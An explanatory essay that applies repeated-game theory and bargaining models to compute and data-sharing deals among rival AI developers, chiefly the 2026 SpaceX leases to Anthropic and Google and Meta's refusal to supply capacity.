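# Can cooperation among AI developers over compute and data last?

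## What do rival AI developers share, and what keeps them sharing?

AI developers are companies that train large AI models, such as those behind the chatbots ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, and charge people and businesses to use them. They compete for customers, researchers and the specialised chips that run the models, but they also do a great deal of business with one another. In May 2026 Anthropic, the maker of Claude, agreed to rent a whole data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, from SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company. SpaceX had bought xAI, Musk's AI developer and the maker of the rival chatbot Grok, in January, according to Axios' *Anthropic will get compute capacity from SpaceX* (2026). Daily Maverick's *Crossed Wires* (2026) reports that Musk posted that Anthropic "hates Western civilisation" three months before the deal and later praised the company's safety work.

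An *arrangement* is any continuing deal between rival developers to share compute or data: a contract, a joint project, or an unwritten understanding. A firm may keep an arrangement even when breaking it would earn more this quarter. Game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on what other people decide, explains why in one line of algebra. The explanation depends on what the firms are sharing, so this section covers that first.

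### Compute, data and deployment capacity

Some companies own large data centres and rent them out. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle do this on the largest scale. Others, including OpenAI and Anthropic, mainly build models and rent most of the computing power they need. The categories overlap, since Google and Amazon also build models and SpaceX now does both. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* drew on Anthropic's prospectus, the document a company publishes before it sells shares to the public. It reported that Amazon and Google own stakes in Anthropic, and that they and Microsoft sell it computing power, resell Claude and compete with it. Anthropic also warned investors in the prospectus that these suppliers might favour their own models in pricing, placement or access to computing power, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*.

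*Compute* is computing power for AI, measured in chips, megawatts of electricity or dollars of rent. Colossus 1, a data centre in Memphis, has more than 220,000 Nvidia chips and draws over 300 megawatts. Compute is what economists call a rival good, because if Anthropic uses a chip for an hour, nobody else can use it for that hour.

Competition for compute also occurs inside each firm, between training new models and running finished ones for users. The compute a developer has for its users is its *deployment capacity*. Anthropic treats its compute as "a single, shared resource across all workloads", according to its prospectus, as quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. In the first half of 2026, it spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure. At most 27% of that went to serving customers, and most of the rest went to training, research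 and its own use of Claude.

When an AI developer is short of deployment capacity, users face limits on how much they can use its product. Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company had planned to grow tenfold in a year, but its revenue and usage grew at an annualized rate of 80 times in the first quarter of 2026. Customers ran into usage caps. Anthropic's *Higher usage limits for Claude and a compute deal with SpaceX* announced both the deal and a doubling of the five-hour allowance for the company's coding product on paid plans. So a firm that rents chips to a rival may be helping it serve customers that both of them want.

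SpaceX could rent out computing capacity cheaply because Colossus 1 was partly idle. Grok had attracted fewer users than Musk expected, according to Daily Maverick. Sharing a rival good causes no dispute while there is enough for everyone, but disputes start when the owner wants it back. In June, Musk described the rental as short-term and said he might reclaim the capacity, according to Huxiu's *SpaceX与Anthropic和谷歌签署超700亿美元算力租赁协议，年化收入达260亿美元* (2026). The commitments have grown since then, and Anthropic has now agreed to pay SpaceX up to $120.5 billion over terms that run into 2029, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*.

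Unlike compute, data is a non-rival good, meaning one firm can give another a copy and still have all of it. It includes the text and images on which developers train models, records of what users ask, and the answers models produce. Software can be shared in the same way. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* that because AI systems are so easy to duplicate, their makers can spread the huge cost of training over millions of running copies.

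That makes data easy to share and also easy to take. Developers can train a model on the answers of a rival's model, a technique called distillation. Huxiu reported that xAI trained its coding model on Claude's answers for months, and that after Anthropic cut off its access, xAI engineers continued through personal accounts and an intermediary until at least mid-May 2026. If the report is right, xAI was still copying from Anthropic after its parent company had announced the Memphis rental. Anthropic can't take back what another company's model has learned, whereas SpaceX can take back its chips when a contract ends.

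### Six terms, and two cafés with a van

Two cafés that compete for the same breakfast customers might share a delivery van because neither can fill one alone.

Splitting the van's cost and hours is *cooperation*. Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues (2020) use the word this way in *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, for parties that look for ways to become jointly better off. The cafés can cooperate even if they dislike each other and compete over coffee. When both want the van on Saturday morning, they have a *dispute*. A *breakdown* occurs when the arrangement ends although another available settlement would have been better for both. For example, the cafés might quarrel, sell the van and each pay couriers more than the van ever cost, when taking alternate Saturdays would have left both better off. If the van wears out and neither café wants another, the arrangement ends without a breakdown.

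*Defection* means breaking the terms while appearing to keep them, as when one café uses the shared van for a private catering job and logs the trip as shared deliveries. Dafoe and colleagues give the everyday example of a driver waiting for a parking space who would happily let the cars behind him pass, except that one of them might take the space.

A rival can *exit* the arrangement, as when one café gives notice and buys its own van. Contracts between AI developers allow for this too. According to the SpaceX prospectus that Willison (2026) quotes, either side may end the agreements with Anthropic on 90 days' notice. A *merger* puts the rivals, or the thing they dispute, under one owner. One café could buy the other, or buy the other's half of the van and charge it by the trip. SpaceX merged with xAI, and it holds an option to buy the coding start-up Cursor for $60 billion.

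Writers on AI safety often use "cooperate" and "defect" more narrowly. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) say a company cooperates if it keeps up an acceptable level of investment in safe and responsible development, and defects if it falls below that level. The same logic applies to chips and data. Askell and colleagues also stress that companies that cooperate on one thing may still compete hard on everything else.

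### When cheating costs more than it earns

Suppose two developers agree to share compute. While both keep the deal, each earns 10 units of money per period, say a quarter. A firm that cheats while its partner keeps the deal earns 14 in that period, perhaps by running its own jobs on the partner's share of the chips. The partner earns less than 6 in that period, and the exact amount doesn't affect the result. The partner then ends the arrangement, and from the next period on each firm earns 6 per period on its own, which is its *outside option*.

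If the two firms dealt with each other only once, both would cheat. Askell and colleagues describe the choice in terms of *p*, the probability a firm assigns to its partner cooperating. If the partner cooperates, a firm earns 14 by cheating and 10 by keeping the deal. If the partner cheats, it earns 6 by cheating and less than 6 by keeping the deal. Cheating therefore earns more whatever *p* is. In this prisoner's dilemma, even two firms that trust each other completely end up with 6 each instead of 10.

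Repetition changes the incentive to cheat because a firm that cheats today gives up income later. How much that matters depends on the *discount factor*, δ, a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much the firm values next period's earnings relative to this period's. If δ is 0.9 per quarter, a dollar next quarter is worth 90 cents now, and a dollar two quarters from now is worth δ², or 81 cents.

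Start with a firm that keeps the deal for good. It earns 10 now, 10 next period, 10 in the period after that, and so on:

10 + 10δ + 10δ² + … = 10 / (1 − δ)

The right-hand side follows because the stream is the same starting from any period. Its value V is therefore 10 now plus δ times V for the periods that follow, and solving V = 10 + δV gives V = 10 / (1 − δ).

A firm that cheats now earns 14 once and 6 a period from then on:

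14 + 6δ + 6δ² + … = 14 + 6δ / (1 − δ)

Keeping the deal is at least as good when

10 / (1 − δ) ≥ 14 + 6δ / (1 − δ)

Multiply both sides by (1 − δ), which is positive, and the condition becomes 10 ≥ 14(1 − δ) + 6δ, or 10 ≥ 14 − 8δ. Rearranged, 8δ ≥ 4, so

δ ≥ (14 − 10) / (14 − 6) = 0.5

Cheating earns a firm an extra 4 once and costs it 4 in every later quarter. The firm keeps the deal if those losses, valued today, add up to at least 4, which happens when it values next quarter's money at half or more of this quarter's. Waiting to cheat doesn't help, because the firm faces the same calculation next quarter.

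| Discount factor | Value of keeping the deal | Value of cheating now |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 14.3 | 16.6 |
| 0.5 | 20 | 20 |
| 0.8 | 50 | 38 |

The discount factor reflects both how much a firm discounts future money and the chance that the arrangement will end before the next period for reasons other than cheating, such as a takeover, a new law or a better offer. Discounting money alone wouldn't put a healthy company below the 0.5 threshold, since that would mean halving the value of money every three months. But a firm that discounts money by 5% a quarter and gives the deal a 50% chance of surviving the quarter has an effective discount factor of 0.95 × 0.5, or about 0.48, which is below the threshold, so it cheats.

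Earnings matter as much as patience. If a surge in demand raises the reward for cheating from 14 to 18, the threshold climbs to 8/12, or about 0.67. If the shared project improves and each firm earns 12 from keeping it, the threshold falls to 0.25. A small advantage from cheating and a large shared gain are two of the five factors that Askell and colleagues list as helping companies cooperate. A third is a bad outcome for everyone if cooperation fails. Here each firm would earn 6 in that case, so a firm with a better outside option is harder to keep in the project. All of these numbers will soon change in a market where one developer's usage grew eight times faster than it had planned.

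An arrangement is *self-enforcing* if it lasts because each side gains by keeping it, without a court. Rivals can also use contracts that a court enforces. *CoopEval* (2026), a benchmark of how AI agents behave in such dilemmas, describes a contract as a change to the payoffs through side payments, in which whatever one player gives up another receives. If a cheat had to pay its partner 4, cheating would earn 14 − 4 = 10, the same as honesty, and the discount factor would no longer matter. Rivals can write such clauses for things a judge can check, like megawatts delivered or invoices paid, but must rely on the repeated game for the rest.

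### What the 0.5 takes for granted

If both firms know that their deal ends in the twelfth quarter, each will cheat in that quarter because there is no later cooperation to lose. Both expect this, so they have no reason to be honest in the eleventh quarter either. The same reasoning applies to every earlier quarter, so the deal never starts. This is why *CoopEval* calls it crucial that players not know when the repetition ends. A contract with a final date can still hold if both sides think they may well renew it. A belief that the whole contest will soon be over would do more damage. Askell and colleagues observe that if AI progress is rapid enough, developers face something closer to a one-off game. A firm that thinks the next model will settle who wins has little reason to protect its reputation for honesty.

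The calculation also assumes that cheating is caught immediately. In practice, as Askell and colleagues say of their own simple model, it may be unclear whether a company is keeping an agreement, so the other side doesn't know when to respond. A company renting chips can tell whether they are switched on, but Anthropic could not so easily tell who was behind a personal account that sent Claude coding questions. If cheating stays hidden for several periods, the cheater collects 14 in each one, and the threshold rises.

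The calculation assumes that the injured firm would end the deal permanently. It has a reason to do so if it expects its partner to keep cheating, because sharing with a cheat earns less than 6. But once the deal ends, both firms lose 4 a period and would gain by resuming it, and a partner that expects to be forgiven has much less to fear. SpaceX now makes more than half its money from renting compute to Anthropic and Google, according to *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google* (Udinmwen, 2026), so walking away would cost it heavily. Ending the deal permanently is also the harshest possible punishment, since a firm can always secure 6, so 0.5 is the lowest threshold that any plan of retaliation can achieve, and milder plans work only if firms are more patient.

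*Playing Against the Machine* (Anwar and Georgalos, 2026) shows the size of that difference. In its experiment, 234 people played a repeated prisoner's dilemma, most of them against a chatbot running on OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and the rest against each other. Each player earned 30 points when both cooperated, 37 for cheating a cooperator and 17 when both cheated, so the formula above gives a threshold of 7/20, or 0.35. For one family of more forgiving strategies, the threshold was about 0.65. Each round had an 80% chance of being followed by another, which is above both thresholds. Even so, people who could not talk to the chatbot cooperated in only 49% of rounds, although the chatbot nearly always opened with cooperation. One conversation before the first round raised that to 84%.

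The participants were students playing for about £15, and company executives may behave differently. But the result affects how to read the threshold. A high enough discount factor makes lasting cooperation possible, but mutual cheating is still an equilibrium, because a firm that expects its rival to cheat can't do better by cooperating. Talking helped because it changed what players expected. The remaining two of Askell and colleagues' five factors are trust and how much a firm stands to lose if it cooperates and its partner doesn't. Neither is in the formula, yet both affect whether a firm is willing to cooperate first. Anwar and Georgalos also found that players almost always kept their promises to cooperate, but carried out their threats to punish only about half the time when their partner defected.

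### Who else pays

The example doesn't specify where the 10 comes from. It might come from using chips that would otherwise stand idle, in which case customers get faster service and nobody loses. It might equally come from two data centre owners agreeing to keep rents high. Cooperation would then mean holding the price, cheating would mean secretly undercutting it, and the 6 would be what each earns in a price war. The threshold would still be 0.5. Hammond and colleagues treat undesirable cooperation separately, as collusion, and markets are their standard case. Dafoe and colleagues add that parties who are good at cooperating can use the skill to shut others out. For example, two large firms might swap spare compute with each other and refuse it to a smaller developer.

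Askell and colleagues also argue that a price war is a failure of cooperation among sellers that mostly benefits their customers. They think a race to cut corners on safety is different, since it leaves both the companies and the public worse off. So whether a lasting arrangement between AI developers is good depends on whether it prevents something like a price war or something like a race to cut corners on safety. For example, if two cloud companies agreed to keep chip rental prices high, ending the agreement would help their customers.

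## On what terms do rivals now rent compute to each other?

Chip rents rose steeply in 2026 without any known agreement among data centre owners to raise them. Demand grew faster than companies could build data centres. The hourly rent for Nvidia's H100 chip, introduced in 2022, rose 60% in a year on one-year contracts, according to figures from the research firm SemiAnalysis in Hindustan Times' *The desperate hunt for AI computing power is upending Silicon Valley*. Chips normally get cheaper to rent as they age and faster ones replace them.

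Contract terms have become stricter too. Companies of any size could once rent a cluster of chips from Amazon without signing up for years or paying a large sum in advance. Cloud companies now require multiyear contracts and often want as much as 30% upfront, and some make a start-up find a guarantor who will pay if it can't. On a three-year contract with level payments, 30% is nearly eleven months' rent.

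Even modest amounts of compute are hard to find. Last year a start-up backed by the investor Y Combinator needed 120 chips for two months and could not get a suitable contract, so Y Combinator set up a cluster for its own companies. Arcee, a small developer, lost a deal for capacity when its partner's data centre ran late. Part of the demand behind these prices comes from buyers who sign for more than they need in case they can't get it later. Some who guessed too high are now reselling the surplus.

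Even a company that owns data centres may have to ration compute among its own projects. Google paid $2.7 billion in 2024 to bring back the AI researcher Noam Shazeer. Less than two years later, he told one of his teams that Google had moved some of its compute to another project, and he left for OpenAI shortly afterwards. Hindustan Times also reports that Sergey Brin, Google's co-founder, sometimes overrides the company's formal process for sharing out compute.

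Musk says that rents are rising for large linked clusters of the kind used for training and falling for lots of fewer than about 5,000 chips, according to Daily Pakistan's *Google, Anthropic commit Billions to SpaceX as Musk expands AI Empire*. He rents out large clusters, so he has an interest in saying this, and the start-ups' search for small clusters casts doubt on his claim that rents for small lots are falling. But the deals between rival developers are all for large clusters, where he says rents are rising.

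### How the SpaceX lease grew

In late March 2026 Tom Brown, a co-founder of Anthropic, visited Musk at xAI's offices in Hawthorne, California, to arrange a compute rental. Use of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding product, had grown so fast that Claude had frequent outages. On 6 May Anthropic announced that it would rent all of Colossus 1. It did not give the price, length or exit terms.

Musk wrote on X that SpaceX "reserves the right to reclaim the compute" if Anthropic's AI harms humanity. Roytburg (2026) pointed out in *Elon Musk called Anthropic 'evil' 3 months ago* that the press release contained no such clause and that it was unclear whether the contract did. No contract made public since then confirms it. The condition would give a competitor's chief executive a loosely worded reason to switch off part of Claude. But the ordinary notice clause already lets SpaceX leave without giving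 a reason, so the condition would matter only if it let SpaceX act during the notice period or before either side may give notice.

The prospectus passage that Willison quotes disclosed the price on 20 May, along with the 90-day notice clause. Anthropic would pay $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, with a reduced fee in May and June. That comes to about $45 billion over three years.

Eight days later Musk downplayed the total. He wrote that SpaceX had agreed to a 180-day lease, which either side could then end with 90 days' notice, and had "not committed to leasing Colossus for years", as CNA reported. He said SpaceX had asked for the short term in case it needed the chips back, but would not leave Anthropic "hanging". On 1 June he added that the deal might end, or continue at a lower, equal or higher price, according to Stocktwits' *Elon Musk Says Anthropic-SpaceX Deal Is Short-Term*.

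The final prospectus of 12 June supports a minimum term of six months, rather than the nine that 180 days followed by 90 days' notice would make if read literally. It set an initial period of three months, after which either side could give 90 days' notice, according to *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), a newsletter article that quotes the two companies' filings side by side. By then the lease covered about 325,000 chips, up from 220,000 in the May announcement, because it had expanded to Colossus II, SpaceX's newer group of data centres.

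SpaceX also trains Grok 5 at Colossus II. It acknowledged in the prospectus that it has to divide capacity between its own needs and Anthropic's, according to Tesla Mag's *SpaceX loue 325 000 GPU à Anthropic pour 1,25 milliard par mois*. Anthropic keeps ownership of its models and data while they run on SpaceX's machines.

In late September, Reuters saw a confidential draft of Anthropic's prospectus that put its possible spending with SpaceX at up to $84.5 billion, according to CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout*. The ceiling was $120.5 billion in the version that Anthropic filed publicly on 26 October. Anthropic expects SpaceX to finish delivering the capacity in December and expects to pay about $3.1 billion a month after that.

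The October terms also changed when the companies can cancel. Each of the two agreements now has an initial period during which neither company can cancel it, ending in January 2027 for one and March 2027 for the other. Once that period ends, either company can cancel the agreement on 90 days' written notice. Anthropic's amended filing of 10 November kept these terms, according to IBTimes UK's *SpaceX in Mad Dash to Finish New Data Centres*.

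Cape Fear Advisors calculates that even at the full rate, Anthropic would not reach $120.5 billion until the second half of 2029. Either the leases now run past May 2029, or the ceiling includes payments that neither company expects.

### Why the chips were worth more to the tenant

In May the same building was worth far more to Anthropic than to its owner, SpaceX. In the first three months of 2026 SpaceX's AI division, which includes Grok and the social network X, took in $818 million, made an operating loss of about $2.5 billion and spent $7.7 billion on capital projects, according to SpaceX's *Free Writing Prospectus* (2026), a document for investors. The analyst Antoine Chkaiban estimated for Roytburg that Grok was earning less than $1 billion a year, while Anthropic was on course for more than $40 billion.

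SpaceX had already paid for Colossus 1, so renting it out cost little beyond electricity and staff. Leaving it half used would have earned almost nothing. The rent is $1.25 billion a month, more than four times the entire AI division's previous revenue.

The site also suited Anthropic's work better than SpaceX's. SpaceX had trouble linking it to two other campuses more than ten miles away, and the site's network was ageing, according to Constantin's *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (2026), which cites Bloomberg. The site also held several generations of Nvidia chips. These problems matter most in training, where thousands of chips work on one model and keep exchanging results, so a slow link or an old chip holds up the rest. Answering users' questions can be split into many small jobs that run separately. Anthropic wanted the capacity mainly to answer questions from Claude's subscribers,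 according to The Deep Dive's *SpaceX S-1 Reveals Anthropic Is Paying $1.25 Billion a Month*.

Anthropic had more demand than it could serve. In the first half of 2026 it took in $16.29 billion and spent $2.38 billion on serving customers, or about 15 cents per dollar of revenue, according to Tom's Hardware. Anthropic can therefore earn several times an extra chip's rent by using the chip to serve customers it would otherwise turn away. Its margin on SpaceX's chips is probably thinner, because 15 cents is an average and Anthropic says short-term compute usually costs more per unit.

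SpaceX could earn little by using the building itself, while Anthropic could earn a large sum from it, so any rent between those two amounts left both companies better off. That explains the first lease better than the later ones. SpaceX did not have the same trouble with Colossus II, whose newer chips are all of one generation, and by autumn it had other customers for its capacity. The more a third company will pay for the chips, the less SpaceX gains from renting to Anthropic in particular.

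### What 90 days' notice secures

At $3.1 billion a month, 90 days' notice secures

3 × $3.1 billion = $9.3 billion

which is just under 8% of $120.5 billion. Once the initial periods are over, that is all SpaceX can count on receiving at any moment when neither side has given notice.

For now SpaceX can count on somewhat more. If either side gave notice as early as possible, the agreement with the January date would end in April 2027 and the one with the March date around the end of May or June, depending on the exact contract dates. The published terms don't show how the $3.1 billion monthly rent is split between them. If nearly all of it came from the agreement that can end first, SpaceX would be sure of about four months' rent, or $12.4 billion. If nearly all of it came from the other agreement, and that ran to the end of June, SpaceX would be sure of seven months' rent, or $21.7 billion.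 Both estimates assume Anthropic pays the full rate from 1 December. So in early December, about 10% to 18% of the headline figure is firm.

Under the June terms, the committed part was six months' rent, at most $7.5 billion out of about $45 billion, or roughly 17%. So the amount SpaceX can rely on has grown with the lease, but not as a share of the total.

SpaceX's dependence on the lease has grown much faster. A single buyer, listed as "Customer B" in SpaceX's filing, supplied 34.5% of its revenue in the third quarter, up from 19.5% in the second. *Anthropic is SpaceX's biggest customer, bringing in a third of revenue* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Bloomberg identified the buyer as Anthropic. That put Anthropic ahead of the US government, for years SpaceX's main source of income. The share works out to about $5 billion, while SpaceX's AI division invested $16.4 billion in the same quarter.

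Bret Johnsen, SpaceX's chief financial officer, told investors in October that new compute was paying for itself in under a year at current prices, according to IBTimes UK's *'Misanthropic and Evil'*. Even on that estimate, the committed rental periods cover only part of the time SpaceX needs to recover its costs. SpaceX is counting on Anthropic staying or on finding another tenant at a similar price. It assured the US stock market regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), that finding one would be easy.

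### Will either company leave in 2027?

On 11 November, about a week before Anthropic's shares began trading, an X account posted a purported summary of a meeting between Anthropic and financial analysts. According to the post, the SpaceX contract would not run beyond mid-2027. Infobae reported that neither company had confirmed the claim. Musk replied that SpaceX would be happy to take the capacity back but that he expected the opposite, according to Clubic's *Anthropic pourrait abandonner rapidement son partenariat avec SpaceX*.

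The middle of 2027 is also roughly when the agreements would end if someone gave notice at the first opportunity, so an analyst who heard that Anthropic was committed only until then might have reported that it had decided to leave. A decision to leave is still plausible, because Anthropic has begun leasing chips directly and placing them in data centres that other companies operate for it, and much of the capacity it has ordered elsewhere starts to arrive in 2027.

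A week after the post, Musk gave a very different account at the New York Times' DealBook Summit, saying Anthropic had described renting another 10 gigawatts from SpaceX as its "highest probability outcome". That would be more than 30 times the power of Colossus 1. SpaceX expected to have 2.5 to 3 gigawatts running by the end of 2026, and Musk said he would be surprised by less than 13 by the end of 2027. The extra 10 gigawatts would take up about all the capacity SpaceX expects to add in 2027.

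Musk gave no delivery dates and did not say Anthropic had agreed to pay, and Anthropic has announced no such order. He also has a reason to talk up demand. In November SpaceX announced plans to spend more than $74 billion on two new computing campuses, and he has complained that lenders have almost stopped financing companies that depend solely on AI data centres.

According to TecnoAndroid's *Anthropic e SpaceX*, the investor Chamath Palihapitiya has suggested a third possibility, that if compute became scarcer still, SpaceX could give Anthropic its 90 days' notice and then charge two or three times as much. Musk's remark in June that a renewal might come at a higher price is consistent with that. None of these accounts can be tested before January, because neither company can give notice until then.

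### Google as tenant and landlord

SpaceX signed a similar lease with Google within a month of the Anthropic announcement. According to Bloomberg Law's *SpaceX Inks $30 Billion Computing Power Deal With Google* (2026), Google agreed to pay $920 million a month from October 2026 through June 2029, or about $30 billion, and could terminate if SpaceX failed to deliver the chips by 30 September. The lease covers about 110,000 Nvidia chips and the processors and memory to run them. Google said it needed the capacity to meet fast-growing demand for Gemini Enterprise, its platform for business AI agents. After 31 December 2026, either side can cancel on 90 days' notice, which guarantees SpaceX about $2.8 billion in rent once notice is given.

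Google pays SpaceX about $8,400 a month per chip, more than twice the roughly $3,800 Anthropic paid in June under the terms in SpaceX's final prospectus. Differences in the chips may explain some of the gap, since Colossus 1 mixes older models with newer ones. The rest may be because Google signed later, in a tightening market, or because SpaceX no longer needed a first customer.

Musk said in late November that Google wanted still more SpaceX compute. Kowalski (2026), in *Musk Says Google Wants More SpaceX Compute*, contrasted this with Google's right to leave from 2027. Neither Google nor SpaceX has announced a contract for the additional compute, and no contract has been announced for Anthropic's 10 gigawatts either.

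Google also rents compute to Anthropic, on very different terms. Anthropic must spend at least $114.5 billion with Google between April 2026 and July 2033. "If our actual spend falls short, we must pay Google the difference," it told investors. Anthropic can end the contract only if Google seriously breaches it and doesn't fix the breach. Amazon and Microsoft have similar terms. The table compares them with the SpaceX leases. It draws on figures that Tom's Hardware took from Anthropic's October filing and on reports of SpaceX's filing on Google.

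| Owner and tenant | Amount | Runs to | When the tenant can leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpaceX to Anthropic | Up to $120.5 billion | 2029 | On 90 days' notice after initial periods ending in January and March 2027 |
| SpaceX to Google | About $30 billion | June 2029 | On 90 days' notice after 31 December 2026 |
| Google to Anthropic | At least $114.5 billion | July 2033 | Only after a serious breach that Google doesn't fix |
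| Amazon to Anthropic | At least $110 billion | April 2036 | Only after a serious breach that Amazon doesn't fix |
| Microsoft to Anthropic | At least $44.9 billion | May 2033 | After a serious breach that Microsoft doesn't fix, or for capacity it doesn't deliver |

The main difference between the contracts is whether the second column gives a maximum ("up to") or a minimum ("at least"). Anthropic would pay SpaceX $120.5 billion only if the leases ran to full term, but it must pay Google, Amazon and Microsoft at least the amounts listed. If demand for Claude fell, Anthropic would bear the loss on those three contracts, but it could shift most of the loss on the SpaceX leases to SpaceX within months.

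In the September draft, Anthropic told investors that about 80% of at least $518 billion in planned spending was non-cancellable or payable regardless of use. At the time, that share consisted of $252.5 billion for Google, Amazon and Microsoft and $161.2 billion in equipment leases with the chip company Broadcom, a total of $413.7 billion. Nearly all the rest was $84.5 billion for SpaceX and an expected $20 billion or so for the chipmaker AMD.

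The SpaceX lease is larger on a yearly basis than it looks in the table. At the full rate, Anthropic would pay SpaceX about $37 billion a year. Its minimum payments to Google, Amazon and Microsoft average about $34 billion a year combined, though it may well spend more. So the compute that Anthropic can give up most easily is also among its largest yearly costs, and SpaceX can withdraw it just as easily.

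### Meta's refusal

Earlier in 2026 Dario Amodei also called Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, to ask for capacity. People familiar with the matter, cited in the Hindustan Times article, said Meta debated whether to supply Anthropic and decided against it for now. They gave no reason for the decision.

Meta may have had better uses for its chips, or may not have wanted to help a competitor at the price on offer. It recently launched a personal AI agent, which needs compute to run. SpaceX had chips that were only half used and a share sale coming. Analysts told Roytburg that a well-known AI customer would help SpaceX persuade investors to value it as a cloud company. Meta's shares have traded since 2012, so it had no such sale to prepare for.

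## Does it matter whether a dispute is zero-sum?

If Meta had rented chips to Anthropic, Meta's own products would have lost every chip-hour that Claude used. Measured in chip-hours, this is a *zero-sum dispute*, meaning that one side gains exactly what the other loses. It may not be zero-sum in dollars, because an hour on the same chip can earn one company more than another. In a *non-zero-sum dispute*, the two sides' combined gain depends on the outcome, so both can lose by fighting or gain by settling.

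Rivals can settle a dispute even when it is zero-sum. Companies do this whenever they agree on a price, because the dispute over price is usually a small part of what they do together.

### A quarrel inside a deal

In 1993 China and India agreed to leave their contested border where it was. *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* (2024), an essay by a political scientist, uses the case to distinguish the thing in dispute from the benefits of having an agreement. The land was zero-sum, and China kept what it held while India got less than it wanted. Any goodwill that followed was a separate benefit and didn't change who held what.

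Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, builds a model on the same separation. Two states choose a deal z, a number between 0 and 1, that gives one state z in each period and the other 1 − z, so the choice of terms is zero-sum. Yet both prefer any deal on offer to none, because each loses something in every period without one. Fearon argues that nearly all cooperation between states takes this form, with states first bargaining over terms and then having to enforce them.

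The two developers in the running example are in the same position. Each earns 10 a quarter inside their arrangement and 6 outside it. Suppose they now disagree about who gets a block of shared chips, and one firm stands to lose x while the other gains x. If the losing firm accepts, it earns 10 − x this quarter and 10 in every later one. If it refuses, it keeps x and still earns 10 this quarter, but the arrangement ends and it earns 6 from the next quarter on. Accepting is at least as good when

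10 − x + 10δ / (1 − δ) ≥ 10 + 6δ / (1 − δ)

which simplifies to

x ≤ δ(10 − 6) / (1 − δ)

The firm accepts a one-off loss of up to 36 at a discount factor of 0.9, but only up to 4 at 0.5. The larger loss is more than it earns from the arrangement in three quarters.

A loss that recurs every quarter is another matter. The firm then earns 10 − x inside the arrangement for as long as it stays, against 6 outside, so it leaves if x is above 4, however patient it is. (The exact limit is a little lower, 4δ, because refusing saves x at once while the cost of leaving starts next quarter.)

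So a patient firm would accept a surcharge of 5 on one quarter's rent, but a permanent rise of 5 a quarter would drive it out. The firm may not know which it faces. If it expects one concession to become the new terms, it will judge a one-off demand by the limit for a recurring loss. At δ = 0.9, it will then refuse anything above 3.6 instead of 36.

Uneven terms also make cheating more tempting for the disadvantaged firm. With equal terms, a firm that could earn 14 by cheating kept the deal if δ was at least 0.5. If the terms move x a quarter from one firm to the other and cheating still pays 14, the disadvantaged firm's threshold is (4 + x)/8, which is 0.625 when x is 1 and 0.875 when x is 3. The favoured firm's threshold falls, but the deal lasts only if both firms keep it. Fearon likewise finds that when two states would lose equally from having no deal, terms closer to an even split are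 easier to enforce. A state with more to lose will accept worse terms.

### Paying, taking turns and trading

Suppose the disputed chips are worth 50 to either firm. At δ = 0.9, the firm that has to give them up refuses, because it would rather leave the arrangement than lose more than 36. But if the firm that gets the chips hands back 20, the other firm's loss falls to 30 and the arrangement survives. This is a *side payment*, money or another benefit that the winning side gives the losing side so that it accepts a settlement. The dispute is still zero-sum, since one firm gains the 30 that the other loses.

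Side payments help more when the two sides value the disputed thing differently. *Cooperation in Two Person Games, Revisited* (Kalai and Kalai, 2011) gives the example of two hot-dog sellers in a beach town. Each day the beach has 200 customers and the airport has 80. Seller 1 makes $3 per customer and seller 2 makes $1, and if they set up in the same place they split the customers equally. Each does better at the beach whatever the other does, so both go there and earn $300 and $100 respectively. If seller 2 went to the airport instead, seller 1 would make $600 and seller 2 would make $80. The total would rise from $400 to $680, but seller 2 would be $20 worse off, so it has no reason to move without a side payment.

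With side payments, the sellers can share the extra $280 equally. Seller 1 takes the beach and pays seller 2 $160 a day, which leaves them with $440 and $240, each $140 better off than before. Kalai and Kalai reach these figures by splitting every pair of payoffs, a for one player and b for the other, into two parts:

(a, b) = ((a − b)/2, (b − a)/2) + ((a + b)/2, (a + b)/2)

Each pair of payoffs splits into a competitive part, which sums to zero, and a common part, which gives both players the same amount. When both sellers are at the beach, for example, ($300, $100) splits into ($100, −$100) and ($200, $200). The settlement adds what the sellers would get from playing the competitive part, ($100, −$100), to the best available common part, ($340, $340). Any two-player game with money payoffs divides this way, so in most disputes the useful question is how much of the conflict is zero-sum.

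The Memphis lease resembles the beach settlement, with Anthropic in seller 1's place. Kalai and Kalai acknowledge that the method requires binding contracts and players who care only about how much money they make on average.

If the sellers could make binding agreements but couldn't pay each other, a standard solution would be to toss a coin each day for the beach. On average they would earn $420 and $140, which is better than $300 and $100. But the total is $120 a day less than it could be, because half the time the beach goes to the seller who makes less from it.

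McAfee and McMillan (1992), in *Bidding rings*, find something similar among buyers who secretly coordinate their bids at an auction. If the members can pay each other and keep newcomers out, they in effect hold a second auction among themselves, which can pass the item to the member who wants it most. If they can't pay each other, they can do no better than all submit the same bid, so the seller can't tell who values the item most. Two developers that want the same block of chips, and can't pay each other because the law forbids it or they are short of cash, would have the same trouble getting it to the one that values it more.

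Firms can take turns losing instead of paying each other. If the firm that loses x this quarter gains x next quarter, and so on, the losses and gains nearly cancel out for a patient firm. The table shows the largest loss a firm accepts before it prefers to leave, assuming as before that a firm that refuses loses the arrangement from the next quarter.

| How often the firm loses x | δ = 0.5 | δ = 0.9 | δ = 0.99 |
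|---|---|---|---|
| Once | 4 | 36 | 396 |
| Every quarter | 2 | 3.6 | 3.96 |
| Every other quarter, gaining x in between | 6 | 68.4 | 788 |

Patience barely affects the middle row but greatly affects the other two. Turn-taking does need each firm to believe that its turn will come. A firm that expects the arrangement to end within the year has a low effective δ, so it won't agree to go second.

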